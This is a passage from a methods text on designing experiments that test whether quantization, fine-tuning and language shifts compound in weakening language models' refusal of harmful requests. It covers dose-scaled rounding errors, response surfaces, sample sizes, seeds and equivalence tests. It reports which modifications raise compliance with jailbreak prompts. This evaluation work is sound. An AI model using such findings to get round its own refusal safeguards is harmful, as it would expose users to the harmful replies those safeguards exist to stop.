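An 8-bit copy is a useful control for quantization. It goes through the same conversion and serving software as a 4-bit copy, but it has 256 levels instead of 16, so its rounding steps are about 17 times finer over the same range. If the 8-bit copy shows as large an interaction as the 4-bit one, coarse rounding is probably not the cause, which may instead be something like a wrong prompt template in the converted file. Kaya's artificial copies, which have errors of the same size in a different pattern, are a stricter control that earlier audits of quantized models lacked.

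Every cell also needs harmless prompts, because fine-tuning may make a model refuse fewer requests of every kind. In Nikkumbh and colleagues' main experiment, refusal of harmless English prompts fell from 9.6% to between 6.0% and 7.2% after fine-tuning. Calculating the same interaction contrast for harmless prompts shows whether the combination affects harmful requests in particular.

A capability test is also necessary because the changes can interact in their effects on capability. Nikkumbh and colleagues scored ordinary answers from 1 to 7. Fine-tuning lowered the average by 0.24 in English but by 0.59 in Korean, so testing capability only in English would have missed more than half of the Korean loss. A combined loss of capability can make the safety losses look sub-additive. A judge with a separate label for incoherent text, like the one Cao and colleagues used, helps detect this.

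The complete experiment is still fairly small, requiring only three training runs. The original model and three fine-tuned versions, each trained with a different seed, make four full-precision models. Adding a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy of each brings the total to 12. Testing all 12 in two languages gives 24 sets of replies to the harmful, harmless and capability prompts. Whether three seeds are enough depends on how small an interaction the researcher needs to detect.

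## What do graded doses add to on-off comparisons?

An on-off experiment applies each change at full strength or not at all. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests and its 4-bit copy with 15%. A copy with rounding errors half as large might comply with 10%, if the loss of safety is proportional to the error. It might instead comply with 6%, so that halving the error makes the copy nearly as safe as the original, or with 14%, so that halving the error hardly helps. The on-off experiment can't distinguish these three cases because it doesn't test the intermediate copy.

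### An interaction in only part of the range

Interactions can depend on the dose too. Suppose quantization and fine-tuning each do one unit of damage at full strength and half a unit at half strength. The model absorbs the first unit with no change in behaviour, and after that compliance rises by 40 points per unit. The rates, again invented, are:

| Rounding error | No fine-tuning | Half the update | Full update |
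|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Half | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Full | 5% | 25% | 45% |

An on-off experiment at full doses gives a contrast of 45 − 5 − 5 + 5 = +40 points. The same experiment at half doses gives a contrast of zero and shows no damage. A third experiment, which starts with both changes at half strength and raises them to full, also gives a contrast of zero (45 − 25 − 25 + 5), but raising each change adds 20 points.

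The contrast for the whole table is the sum of the contrasts for its four quarters, which are 0, 20, 20 and 0. The interaction appears only near the threshold, where one change uses up the tolerance that had masked the other's effect. Three teams could therefore measure the same model correctly and still disagree about whether the losses compound, because they chose different doses.

### Fitting a surface

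Box and Wilson (1951) developed the standard methods for graded doses in *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions*. They wanted to find the best settings for chemical processes. Their approach treats the outcome as a surface whose height depends on the doses, and approximates that surface with a simple formula.

Researchers usually code the doses so that the lowest is −1, the middle 0 and the highest +1. In an example from Purdue University's *Response Surface Methods* (2019), a lecture on the subject, temperatures of −225, −220 and −215 °C become −1, 0 and +1. Doses of 0, ½ and 1 do the same if we double them and subtract 1. The second-order model for two factors is then:

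*y* = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₁x₁² + β₂₂x₂² + β₁₂x₁x₂

The linear terms give the slopes at the centre of the map, the squared terms give the curvature along each axis, and the product term gives the interaction. In an on-off experiment every dose is −1 or +1, so x₁² and x₂² equal 1 in every run. More data at those two levels therefore cannot separate the effects of the squared terms from the constant β₀.

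Adding a few runs at the centre partly solves this problem. Without curvature, the average of the four corners should equal the centre. In Purdue's example, on the purity of oxygen from a chemical plant, the corners averaged 84.0 and the centre 84.2. The difference of −0.2 estimates β₁₁ + β₂₂ but not either one alone, so an upward bend in one factor could cancel a downward bend in the other. NIST's *Response surface designs*, from the handbook of the US standards agency, notes that two levels plus centre points can detect curvature but not fit it. Fitting it takes at least three levels of each factor.

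Several layouts provide them:

| Layout | Runs, two factors | Runs, three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels of everything | 9 | 27 |
| Central composite | about 13 | about 20 |
| Box-Behnken | does not exist | 15 |
| *Coefficients to estimate* | *6* | *10* |

A central composite design adds centre runs and axial points to the corners of the on-off experiment. Each axial point varies one factor while the others stay at the middle. For two factors, the 13 runs are four corners, four axial points and five centre runs. Myers, Khuri and Carter (1986), in *Response Surface Methodology*, explain that Box and Wilson added the axial points to estimate the squared terms efficiently. A researcher can run the corners and centre first and add the axial points only if the centre runs show curvature.

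In a common two-factor version, the axial points lie 1.41 coded units from the centre, so the precision of a prediction depends only on its distance from the centre. On our scale, these points are doses of about −0.21 and 1.21. A negative dose is possible for rounding error, though not for most chemicals. Moving the axial points in to −1 and +1 turns the design into the three-by-three grid, with extra runs at the centre.

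Box-Behnken designs, introduced in 1960, leave out the corners of the design cube, where every factor is at its highest or lowest level. For three factors, they use the midpoints of the cube's 12 edges plus three centre runs. Penn State's *Box-Behnken Designs* recommends them where extreme combinations are a problem. Omitting the corners is a serious disadvantage for safety testing, because the model people will use is the corner with every change at full strength.

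Repeated centre runs, which measure the noise between runs in chemistry, also work differently for language models. Kaya generated 100 replies twice from the same weights, always taking the most probable next token, and each reply was identical both times. A useful repeat therefore needs a new training seed.

The second-order model can misrepresent a threshold. If we fit it by least squares to the threshold table, the product term implies a contrast of 10 points in every quarter, but the true values are 0, 20, 20 and 0. The fitted surface also predicts 9.4% compliance at the centre instead of 5%. A researcher who suspects a threshold should therefore add doses near it and check the individual rates as well as the coefficients.

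The extra doses also don't make the interaction estimate more precise. In a three-by-three grid, x₁x₂ is zero except at the corners, so ordinary least squares uses only the four corners to estimate the product term. The other five models show the shape of the surface, which helps explain an interaction but doesn't help detect a weak one.

### Adding doses instead of effects

Graded doses allow another prediction of the combined effect when there is no interaction. We convert one dose into an equivalent dose of the other and add the doses, rather than adding the two effects. Pharmacologists call this Loewe additivity. *Solving the Problem of Assessing Synergy and Antagonism* gives an example in which 2 units of drug B have the same effect as 0.5 units of drug A. If the drugs don't interact, 1 unit of A with 2 units of B should act like 1.5 units of A. A alone has an effect of 4 at that dose,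 so a combined effect greater than 4 is evidence of synergy.

The method also applies to fine-tuning and quantization. Suppose 4-bit rounding alone raises compliance to 15%, and so does half of the fine-tuning update (the change training made to each weight). The quantized fine-tuned model should then comply as often as a full-precision model with 1.5 times the update. A researcher can build and test that second model.

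With graded doses, the researcher can measure the dose-response curve instead of assuming one. This removes a weakness of the shared-threshold predictions, which differed widely because each assumed a different curve.

In general, let D₁ be the dose of the first change that produces some compliance rate on its own, and D₂ the dose of the second that produces the same rate. Loewe additivity predicts that rate for any pair of doses d₁ and d₂ for which:

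d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂ = 1

Plotted with one dose on each axis, these pairs form a straight line from D₁ to D₂. A line joining combinations with equal effects is called an isobole. If the measured isobole bows towards the origin, the same damage requires less of the two changes than expected, so they reinforce each other. If it bows outwards, the damage requires more than expected.

The threshold table satisfies this rule exactly. The two cells with 25% compliance lie on a straight line that meets each axis at a dose of 1.5, the dose at which either change alone would produce 25%. The contrast of +40 points is therefore compatible with no interaction in Loewe's sense, because combining two doses of the same change would produce the same contrast. A researcher would need more evidence than this contrast to argue that fine-tuning makes the model unusually sensitive to quantization.

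The coefficients of a gently curved surface can also help test whether both changes are doses of the same damage. If they are, the outcome depends only on a weighted sum, c₁x₁ + c₂x₂. Squaring that sum gives c₁²x₁² + 2c₁c₂x₁x₂ + c₂²x₂², so a product term should come with squared terms of a matching size. A large product term without squared terms suggests that the changes are not doses of the same damage.

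*Additive Dose Response Models* notes that Loewe additivity makes sense for two compounds with the same mechanism, while Bliss independence assumes different mechanisms. Loewe additivity also requires the two changes to produce comparable effects. *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* points out that the Loewe prediction is undefined for effects that one of the agents can't reach alone. If quantization makes a model refuse more, no positive dose of a fine-tuning update that weakens refusal will match it. *Analysis of drug combinations* explains that the usual formulas also assume a constant ratio between equally effective doses. If the full rounding error has the same effect as half an update, half the error should have the same effect as a quarter of an update. If the ratio varies, converting the error into an equivalent dose of the update may give a different prediction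 from converting the update into an equivalent dose of error.

### What counts as a dose?

For fine-tuning, the simplest dose is a fraction of the update. Nikkumbh and colleagues built such versions of Tiny Aya without any further training. Training steps are another option, and saved checkpoints provide the intermediate doses with almost no extra work, but damage need not be proportional to steps. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, compliance rose by 22 points over 200 steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps. A proportional rise would have been under 3 points by then. Scaling the update changes only its size, while a checkpoint may also differ from the final model in the direction of its changes.

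Language has no natural dose, since nothing is halfway between English and Swahili. The amount of text available in a language is a rough proxy. In the 23-language study described earlier, average refusal was lower in languages with less text, but the amount of text poorly predicts how fine-tuning affects each language. When Tiny Aya was fine-tuned, flagged answers to harmful requests rose sharply in Korean and hardly at all in Swahili, which has much less text. It is safer to treat languages as separate categories and fit a surface for each.

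Kaya's results count against using bit width as the measure of dose for quantization. The table shows how each quantized copy's compliance differed from the original model's. The Qwen results come from a test that fixed the opening of the reply, and the Llama results come from jailbreak prompts.

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B (points) | Llama-3.2-3B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
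| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Default 4-bit | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

Each format pushes the weights in its own direction, so switching formats changes more than the dose. The cosine similarity between the MXFP4 and default errors was 0.11 in Qwen and 0.07 in Llama, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Three formats with identical bits per weight gave Llama shifts from −10.3 to +1.0 points. At 5 bits, Qwen shifted by +4.1 points in the default style with smaller groups and by −1.2 points in Q4_K_M, a format from different software.

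### Kaya's dose experiment

Kaya solved this problem by scaling a single rounding error. If W is the original weights and E is the error 4-bit rounding adds to them, then W + *a*E is a model with dose *a* of that error. A dose of 0 is the original model, 1 is equivalent to the 4-bit copy, and −1 reverses the sign of every error.

The study compared copies of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with their originals on the same prompts. The fixed-opening test used 562 harmful requests, and the jailbreak test used 400. Kaya registered the main tests in advance.

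An 8-bit copy of each model served as a control, since its refusal rate should not change. In the fixed-opening test, only 8%, 35% and 7% of the three copies' replies matched the original model's word for word, and the judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests. But the label changes went in both directions, so the refusal rates shifted by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, all within the noise. Counting changed labels would therefore make a harmless modification look damaging.

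At 4 bits, the two opposite shifts described earlier were distinguishable from this noise: a rise of 6.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8) and a fall of 10.3 for Llama (6.2 to 14.0). Kaya's own labels for a sample of the Qwen replies gave a larger but much less certain rise of 19.4 points (6.0 to 33.4). The Qwen3-4B results show why a second set of prompts is worthwhile. The model's compliance rose by 10.0 points on the 200 jailbreak prompts used to develop the test but by only 3.8 on the 400 new ones, and the smaller rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

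The artificial errors of the same size, three shuffled and three random for each model, had almost no effect on average, but individual errors changed Llama's refusal by −7.3 to +6.5 points. Error size is therefore not a usable dose either, because two errors of the same size can change refusal in opposite directions. The evidence is weaker for Llama than for Qwen because Llama's three shuffled errors alone changed refusal by an average of −4.8 points, almost half the real shift.

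Scaling the real error gave a much more orderly result. The quality columns show how much less probability each model assigned to the original model's replies to harmless prompts, in natural-log units per token.

| Dose *a* | Qwen2.5-3B shift (points) | Qwen2.5-3B quality loss | Llama-3.2-3B shift (points) | Llama-3.2-3B quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.0 | 0.131 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
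| ½ | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| 1 | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| 2 | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |

Compliance shifts nearly linearly with the rounding error, with slopes of +4.6 points per unit of error for Qwen (3.3 to 5.9) and −7.2 for Llama (−8.8 to −5.6). There is no sign of a threshold below which rounding is harmless. Llama's line bends slightly because the mirror image of the error raised compliance by much less than the real error lowered it.

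Quality falls whatever the direction of the error. Each doubling of the dose more than quadruples the quality loss but roughly doubles the refusal shift, so small doses can change refusal before quality visibly drops. At half the error, Llama's compliance with jailbreak requests was 5.8 points lower (p = 0.002), and Kaya considers the quality loss probably too small for an ordinary check to detect. The quality measure favours the original model because it uses that model's own replies.

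Kaya also tested whether movement along the direction in a model's activations that controls refusal would predict the shifts. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit error moved the activations along this direction, and higher doses moved them further. But the activations of several other copies moved nearly as far without the copies complying more. In Llama, the doubled error affected behaviour more than the normal error did, yet moved the activations the opposite way. For now, testing the model's replies is the only dependable way to measure a dose's effect.

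### The closest tests of an interaction

Kaya didn't combine quantization with fine-tuning, but did check whether quantization's effect depends on how a request is worded. Each contrast below is quantization's effect on reworded SORRY-Bench requests minus its effect on the originals, in points, with a 95% interval.

| Model | Default 4-bit | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.9 (−2.1 to 8.1) | −2.3 (−9.6 to 4.6) |
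| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.0 (−5.6 to 7.9) | +5.0 (−1.5 to 11.9) |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.5 (−6.2 to 2.7) | −2.3 (−6.2 to 1.7) |

All six intervals include zero. But each also includes an interaction of 6 points in at least one direction, so the results rule out only large effects.

A different comparison suggests that quantization can interact with test conditions. Llama's 10.3-point drop on the jailbreak prompts almost disappeared when Kaya used the same prompts but fixed the opening of the reply (a change of −1.3 points, interval −5.8 to 3.5). The difference is 9.0 points, with a rough interval of 3 to 15 if the two estimates are treated as independent. This suggests the rounding error mostly affected how Llama began its replies. However, fixing the opening also raised the original model's compliance, so some of the difference could come from the change in baseline.

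### A design for two graded changes

Kaya's method could extend to fine-tuning as follows. This is a proposal, not a published result.

1. Fine-tune the original model W and record the update Δ, the total change to each weight.
2. Make three full-precision models, W + *b*Δ, with *b* at 0, ½ and 1.
3. Quantize each of the three and record its own rounding error, E*_b*.
4. Test W + *b*Δ + *a*E*_b* with *a* at 0, ½ and 1, which gives nine models.

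The researcher would then fit the second-order model in log-odds, so that it can't predict rates below 0% or above 100%:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = γ₀ + γ₁*a* + γ₂*b* + γ₁₁*a*² + γ₂₂*b*² + γ₁₂*ab*

Because the doses here run from 0 to 1, γ₁₂ is the log-odds contrast between the four corner models. Kaya's results give some support for using the log-odds scale. Llama's published rates imply log-odds changes of about −0.24, −0.43 and −0.78 at half, full and double the error, so the changes are nearly proportional to the error.

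Step 3 matters because rounding depends on the weights. Suppose the available levels are 0.1 apart. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.43 to 0.44, both values round to 0.4, so quantization erases the update. If fine-tuning moves another weight from 0.445 to 0.455, the rounded value jumps from 0.4 to 0.5, ten times the intended change. Adding the original model's error to the fine-tuned weights would miss both effects and give a model that quantization would not produce.

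The artificial model, W + Δ + E₀, is still useful as a control. Comparing it with the other corners shows whether fine-tuning changes how the model responds to the same error. Comparing it with the real combination, W + Δ + E₁, shows how much of the interaction comes from the change in the error. An on-off experiment can't separate these two explanations.

With three fine-tuning seeds, the design needs 21 models, because all the seeds share the three models without fine-tuning. Each language needs its own surface but no new models. The difference in γ₁₂ between two languages is the three-way interaction in log-odds. Adding a model with *b* = 1.5 for each seed would help test Loewe additivity. The work is feasible for small models. Kaya's experiments with dozens of copies took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

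The intermediate models are research tools, since nobody deploys half a rounding error, and the surface would apply to only one quantization method.

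## How much data does a test for an interaction need?

An interaction is harder to measure than a single effect because its estimate combines the random error in four compliance rates instead of two. A benchmark can be large enough to show that quantization weakens refusal but far too small to show whether it weakens refusal more in a fine-tuned model.

### Four times the data, or sixteen

Suppose a researcher divides N prompts equally among the four cells of a two-by-two experiment and scores each reply 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise. Let σ² be the variance of a single reply's score, and assume for now that it is the same in every cell.

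The main effect of quantization is the difference between the average for the half of the prompts that went to quantized models and the average for the other half. Each average has variance σ²/(N/2), so their difference has variance 4σ²/N. The interaction contrast adds and subtracts four averages, each with variance σ²/(N/4), so its variance is 16σ²/N. Its standard error, the square root of the variance, is twice that of the main effect.

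An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs four times as much data for the same chance of detection. If it is half as large, it needs sixteen times as much. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, sets out this reasoning and stresses that "half as large" is an assumption about the subject, not a mathematical result. His examples show how much depends on it:

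| Effect in group 1 | Effect in group 2 | Main effect | Interaction | Data needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |

The last row is the encouraging one for safety testing. If quantization doesn't affect the original model's safety but severely degrades the fine-tuned model's, the interaction is as easy to detect as the main effect.

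In the first row, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. The estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times the true interaction, because only an overestimate can be significant. When a small study finds a surprisingly large interaction, the true interaction is therefore probably smaller than the estimate.

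How much more data the interaction needs also depends on which effect we compare it with. If we measure quantization's effect in the original model alone, as in the 0/1 coding described earlier, that effect has a variance of 8σ²/N. The interaction's variance is only twice as large, because we estimate quantization's effect from half of the data.

### The same argument in clinical trials

Walwyn and colleagues trace the dispute over how much data a test for an interaction needs from 1935, when Jerzy Neyman called two-factor interactions "practically undetectable" in experiments of ordinary size. Frank Yates replied that researchers identify interactions over a series of experiments rather than in a single one. In 1978 Richard Peto promoted factorial trials in medicine for a different reason, to answer two questions with the patients needed for one. One well-known trial gave 17,187 patients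 with suspected heart attacks streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. Every patient helped to estimate both drugs' effects, but only on the assumption that the drugs didn't interact.

Later writers warned that testing the interaction itself would need a much larger trial. Byar wrote in 1990 that two-way interactions have four times the variance of main effects, and three-way interactions sixteen times. Green and colleagues wrote in 2002 that a trial would need four times as many patients. Walwyn and colleagues object that this isn't true of factorial trials in general, because Yates defined the interaction as half the contrast, which can be estimated as precisely as a main effect.

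But halving the contrast halves both the estimate and its standard error, so the test gives exactly the same p-value. A contrast of 10 points, for example, becomes an interaction of 5. An interaction that equals the main effect on Yates's scale is a contrast twice as large as the main effect, which is the case in the last row of Gelman's table. The two sides therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how large an interaction to expect.

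The trial of text messages for smokers had outcomes for 1,310 people, and the contrast was −14 points. If the four groups were equal in size, the standard error was about 5.4 points, so the trial had 80% power only for interactions of about 15 points or more. It would probably have missed an interaction of 7 points.

### How many prompts per cell?

Compliance rates don't all have the same variance, so a sample-size calculation should use the rates expected in each cell. If each cell has its own independent prompts, the number per cell is:

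n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀₀(1 − *p*₀₀) + *p*₁₀(1 − *p*₁₀) + *p*₀₁(1 − *p*₀₁) + *p*₁₁(1 − *p*₁₁)] ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest contrast worth detecting, 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

In the earlier example, the original model complies with 5% of requests, the quantized one with 15% and the fine-tuned one with 25%. If the effects add, the model with both changes should comply with 35%.

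| Rate with both changes | Contrast | Prompts per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | +2 points | 11,690 |
| 40% | +5 points | 1,890 |
| 45% | +10 points | 480 |
| 55% | +20 points | 120 |

Detecting the 10-point effect of quantization alone, from 5% to 15%, takes about 140 prompts in each of two cells. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes 480 in each of four cells, or seven times as many replies in total.

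Most refusal benchmarks have a few hundred prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) audits eight evaluation suites and lists sizes for several common ones. The last column of the table below applies the formula above to the same example.

| Benchmark | Harmful prompts | Smallest contrast detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 9.6 points |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 10.4 points |
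| HarmBench | 400 | 10.9 points |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 12.4 points |

These benchmarks can therefore detect a 10-point interaction at best, and only if the prompts are really independent. Detecting changes in a well-defended model is harder. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in harmful replies from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts for each of two models, and that AdvBench has only 22.6% power for the easier one-sided version of that test. Detecting an interaction at such low rates takes even more prompts. If the separate changes each raise compliance from 1% to 2%, distinguishing a combined 4% from the additive prediction of 3% takes about 6,870 prompts per cell.

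Detecting a three-way interaction takes even more data. In the invented experiment with quantization, fine-tuning and a language shift, the three-way term was 6 points. Detecting it would take about 2,310 independent prompts in each of the eight cells.

### Sending the same prompts to every model

Fortunately, nobody has to use different prompts in each cell. Some requests get through to almost any model and others to almost none, and this variation largely cancels if every model gets the same requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between two models question by question for this reason. An interaction requires a double difference for each prompt:

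*d* = reply with both changes − reply with A only − reply with B only + original reply

The average of *d* is the interaction contrast, and its standard error is the standard deviation of *d* divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If all four replies have the same variance and any two have correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the contrast by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of prompts needed.

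The actual saving depends on which refusals each change breaks. Suppose that replies are fixed and neither change restores a refusal, as in the earlier example with 1,000 requests. The combined rate is 45%, so the contrast is 10 points in every row.

| Prompts | Refusals that each change breaks alone | Prompts per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Different in each cell | any | 480 |
| Same in each cell | Fine-tuning breaks all those that quantization breaks | about 230 |
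| Same in each cell | Overlap left to chance | about 105 |
| Same in each cell | No overlap | about 70 |

In the second row, *d* is +1 for 20% of prompts and −1 for 10%. The other 70% score zero and add little noise. In real data, quantization can restore refusals as well as break them, so these savings are close to the best case.

A researcher can replace the guesswork with a pilot study. The variance of *d* can't exceed the average of *d*², so the average *d*² over a few dozen pilot prompts can take the place of the bracket in the formula. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) planned ordinary two-way comparisons similarly, using the share of pilot items on which two configurations gave different answers (32.5%).

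Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969. The example seems to contain a small error, because with its stated correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 727. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take twice that, about 1,450 questions, even with pairing.

There are three common ways to get an interval for the contrast from paired data:

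1. Calculate *d* for each prompt and use the standard error of its average. This is enough for a simple experiment with several hundred prompts.
2. Use a bootstrap. Draw prompts at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, keep all four replies to each prompt together, and recalculate the contrast. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.
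3. Fit a mixed logistic model, which adds a term for each prompt to the logistic regression described earlier, and ideally lets prompts differ in how strongly they respond to each change. Its product term measures the interaction in log-odds, so it answers a different question from the first two methods.

### When prompts are not independent

Many benchmarks contain several versions of the same request. If a model complies with one version, it will probably comply with the others, so ten paraphrases provide less information than ten separate requests. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 separate requests.

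For an interaction, ρ is the correlation between double differences, which may be lower than the correlation between replies. The simplest way to account for this correlation is to resample whole groups, such as all translations of one request. When Miller accounted for grouping in a multilingual mathematics benchmark, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled.

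Repeated replies to the same prompt also form a group. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran 36 programming tasks 13 times each, for 468 results per condition. Its design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At the highest, the 468 results carried about as much information as 38 independent ones.

Repeats help when replies to the same prompt vary. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different labels under different combinations. Even at temperature zero, the labels of 5% to 12% changed, partly because of the judge. But most prompts got the same label every time, and for those a second reply adds nothing. Miller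 also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that can change the average score and may turn random variation between replies into fixed differences between questions, which repeats can't average out.

### Why more prompts can't replace more training runs

Testing a fine-tuned model on more prompts measures it more accurately but can't show what the next training run would produce. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by up to 26.

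With S seeds and n shared prompts, the variance of the average contrast has three parts:

variance = τ²/S + *v*₁/n + *v*₂/(nS)

τ is the standard deviation of the true contrast across seeds, *v*₁ is the variation between prompts common to all seeds, and *v*₂ is the variation specific to each prompt-seed pair. Suppose τ is 4 points and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are both 0.15. The last column shows the standard error a researcher would report after resampling only the prompts.

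| Prompts | Seeds | Actual standard error | Standard error from prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 1 | 4.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 440 | 3 | 3.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 4,400 | 3 | 2.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 440 | 12 | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |

Quadrupling the number of seeds reduces the standard error more than using ten times as many prompts. With three seeds, the standard error would still be 2.3 points even with unlimited prompts. The third row is the most misleading because its reported error is less than a third of the actual error.

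The smaller figure is correct for a narrower question. An interval from resampling prompts describes how these particular models would behave on new prompts of the same kind, which is what a company needs if it has already chosen the one model it will release. An interval from resampling only seeds describes new training runs tested on the same prompts. A claim about the fine-tuning recipe has to allow for both new prompts and new runs, and a claim about language models in general also needs several base models. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about its own results, whose precision depended more on three prompt families and five seeds than on the many closely related prompts within each family.

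*The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced a bootstrap that resamples seeds and test examples together. One experiment compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, an early language model, using 25 training seeds for each and 60 occupations as test examples. The difference between them had a p-value of 0.005 when resampling only seeds, 0.053 when resampling only occupations, and 0.132 when resampling both. A researcher who resampled only seeds could have confidently claimed a difference that resampling both does not support. To apply this method to fine-tuning and quantization, a researcher should resample each fine-tuned model and its quantized copy as a pair.

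However, a bootstrap works poorly with three seeds because they can be resampled in only ten different ways, and the result understates the variation. Calculating one contrast per seed and using the t distribution is safer, because it allows for how hard it is to estimate a spread from so few values. The three invented seeds described earlier gave contrasts of +2, +1 and +4 points. Their average is 2.3, but the 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 6.1, so the sign is uncertain even though all three contrasts are positive.

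With the same assumptions and 440 fixed prompts, a test with three seeds has only about a 55% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction, compared with about 84% for four seeds. The fourth seed helps so much because it lowers the t-test's significance threshold from 4.3 standard errors to 3.2. I would treat four seeds as the minimum for a claim about a fine-tuning recipe, and plan for more if the interaction of interest is smaller than 10 points.

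### A non-significant interaction does not show additivity

Suppose an experiment estimates the contrast at +4 points with a standard error of 3.7. The 95% interval runs from −3.3 to 11.3, so the result is compatible with both perfectly additive losses and an 11-point excess. Reporting that the losses add would be a mistake because, as Nikkumbh and colleagues note, an effect that was not detected may still be present.

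In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) reports how large a change each test could have missed. This minimum detectable change is 2.8 standard errors at the usual 80% power. With 35 HarmBench questions, it was 11 to 23 points, even for simple comparisons between two models. In one comparison, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.1% to 78.6% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, a drop the test couldn't distinguish from noise.

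A related mistake is to infer an interaction because one effect is significant and another is not. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this among the likely reasons so many underpowered studies report interactions. Suppose quantization raises compliance by 8 points in a fine-tuned model (standard error 3) and by 4 points in the original (standard error 2.5). Only the first effect is significant. But the difference between the two effects is 4 points, with a standard error of 3.9 if the estimates are independent, so it is not significant evidence of an interaction.

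Researchers also shouldn't test for an interaction first and then drop it from the analysis if it isn't significant. Walwyn and colleagues cite studies showing that this two-stage procedure can produce too many false positives, and that it biases the estimated effects even when there is no interaction. Under the reporting guideline for factorial trials, researchers should always report the estimated interaction and its precision.

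### Showing that an interaction is small

A researcher needs an equivalence test to support a claim of additivity. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest interaction that wouldn't matter in practice, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Testing each direction at the 5% level is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the interaction lies entirely inside the margin. The invented results below use a margin of ±5 points.

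| Estimated contrast | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.0 | −2.9 to 4.9 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Close enough to additive |
| +1 | 3.7 | −6.3 to 8.3 | −5.1 to 7.1 | Undecided |
| +3 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | An interaction, but a negligible one |
| +9 | 2.0 | 5.1 to 12.9 | 5.7 to 12.3 | An interaction larger than the margin |

An ordinary significance test would give the same result for the first two rows, although only the first supports additivity. It would also give the same result for the last two.

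The researcher must set the margin before seeing the results, since a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to include them. Kaplan uses ±5 points as a reference but acknowledges not fixing it before the measurements. The researcher must also state the margin's scale. For a deployment decision, a sensible margin is the number of extra harmful replies that would change the decision.

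Equivalence tests need slightly more data than ordinary ones. If the losses in the main example are exactly additive, a test needs about 2,020 independent prompts per cell to have an 80% chance of showing that the interaction is within 5 points of zero. If every cell uses the same prompts, and fine-tuning breaks every refusal that quantization breaks, it needs about 685. Both figures rise if the true interaction is small but not zero, because it is then closer to the 5-point margin.

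### Testing several interactions

An experiment with three changes has three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. If all four are zero and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 19%. With 20 interactions, as in a study of many languages, the chance is 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With four interactions, this raises the number of prompts needed for each by 42%, from 480 to about 680 in the main example. With 20, the increase is 90%. Holm's method gives the same protection with fewer prompts. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes such corrections along with paired and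 clustered analysis.

The simplest way to preserve power when testing several interactions is to name one in advance as the main question and describe the others as exploratory. Correcting for multiple tests can otherwise reduce power severely. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts*, one planned test against a margin had a 52% chance of success if the true difference was zero, but only 19% after correction for the other tests.

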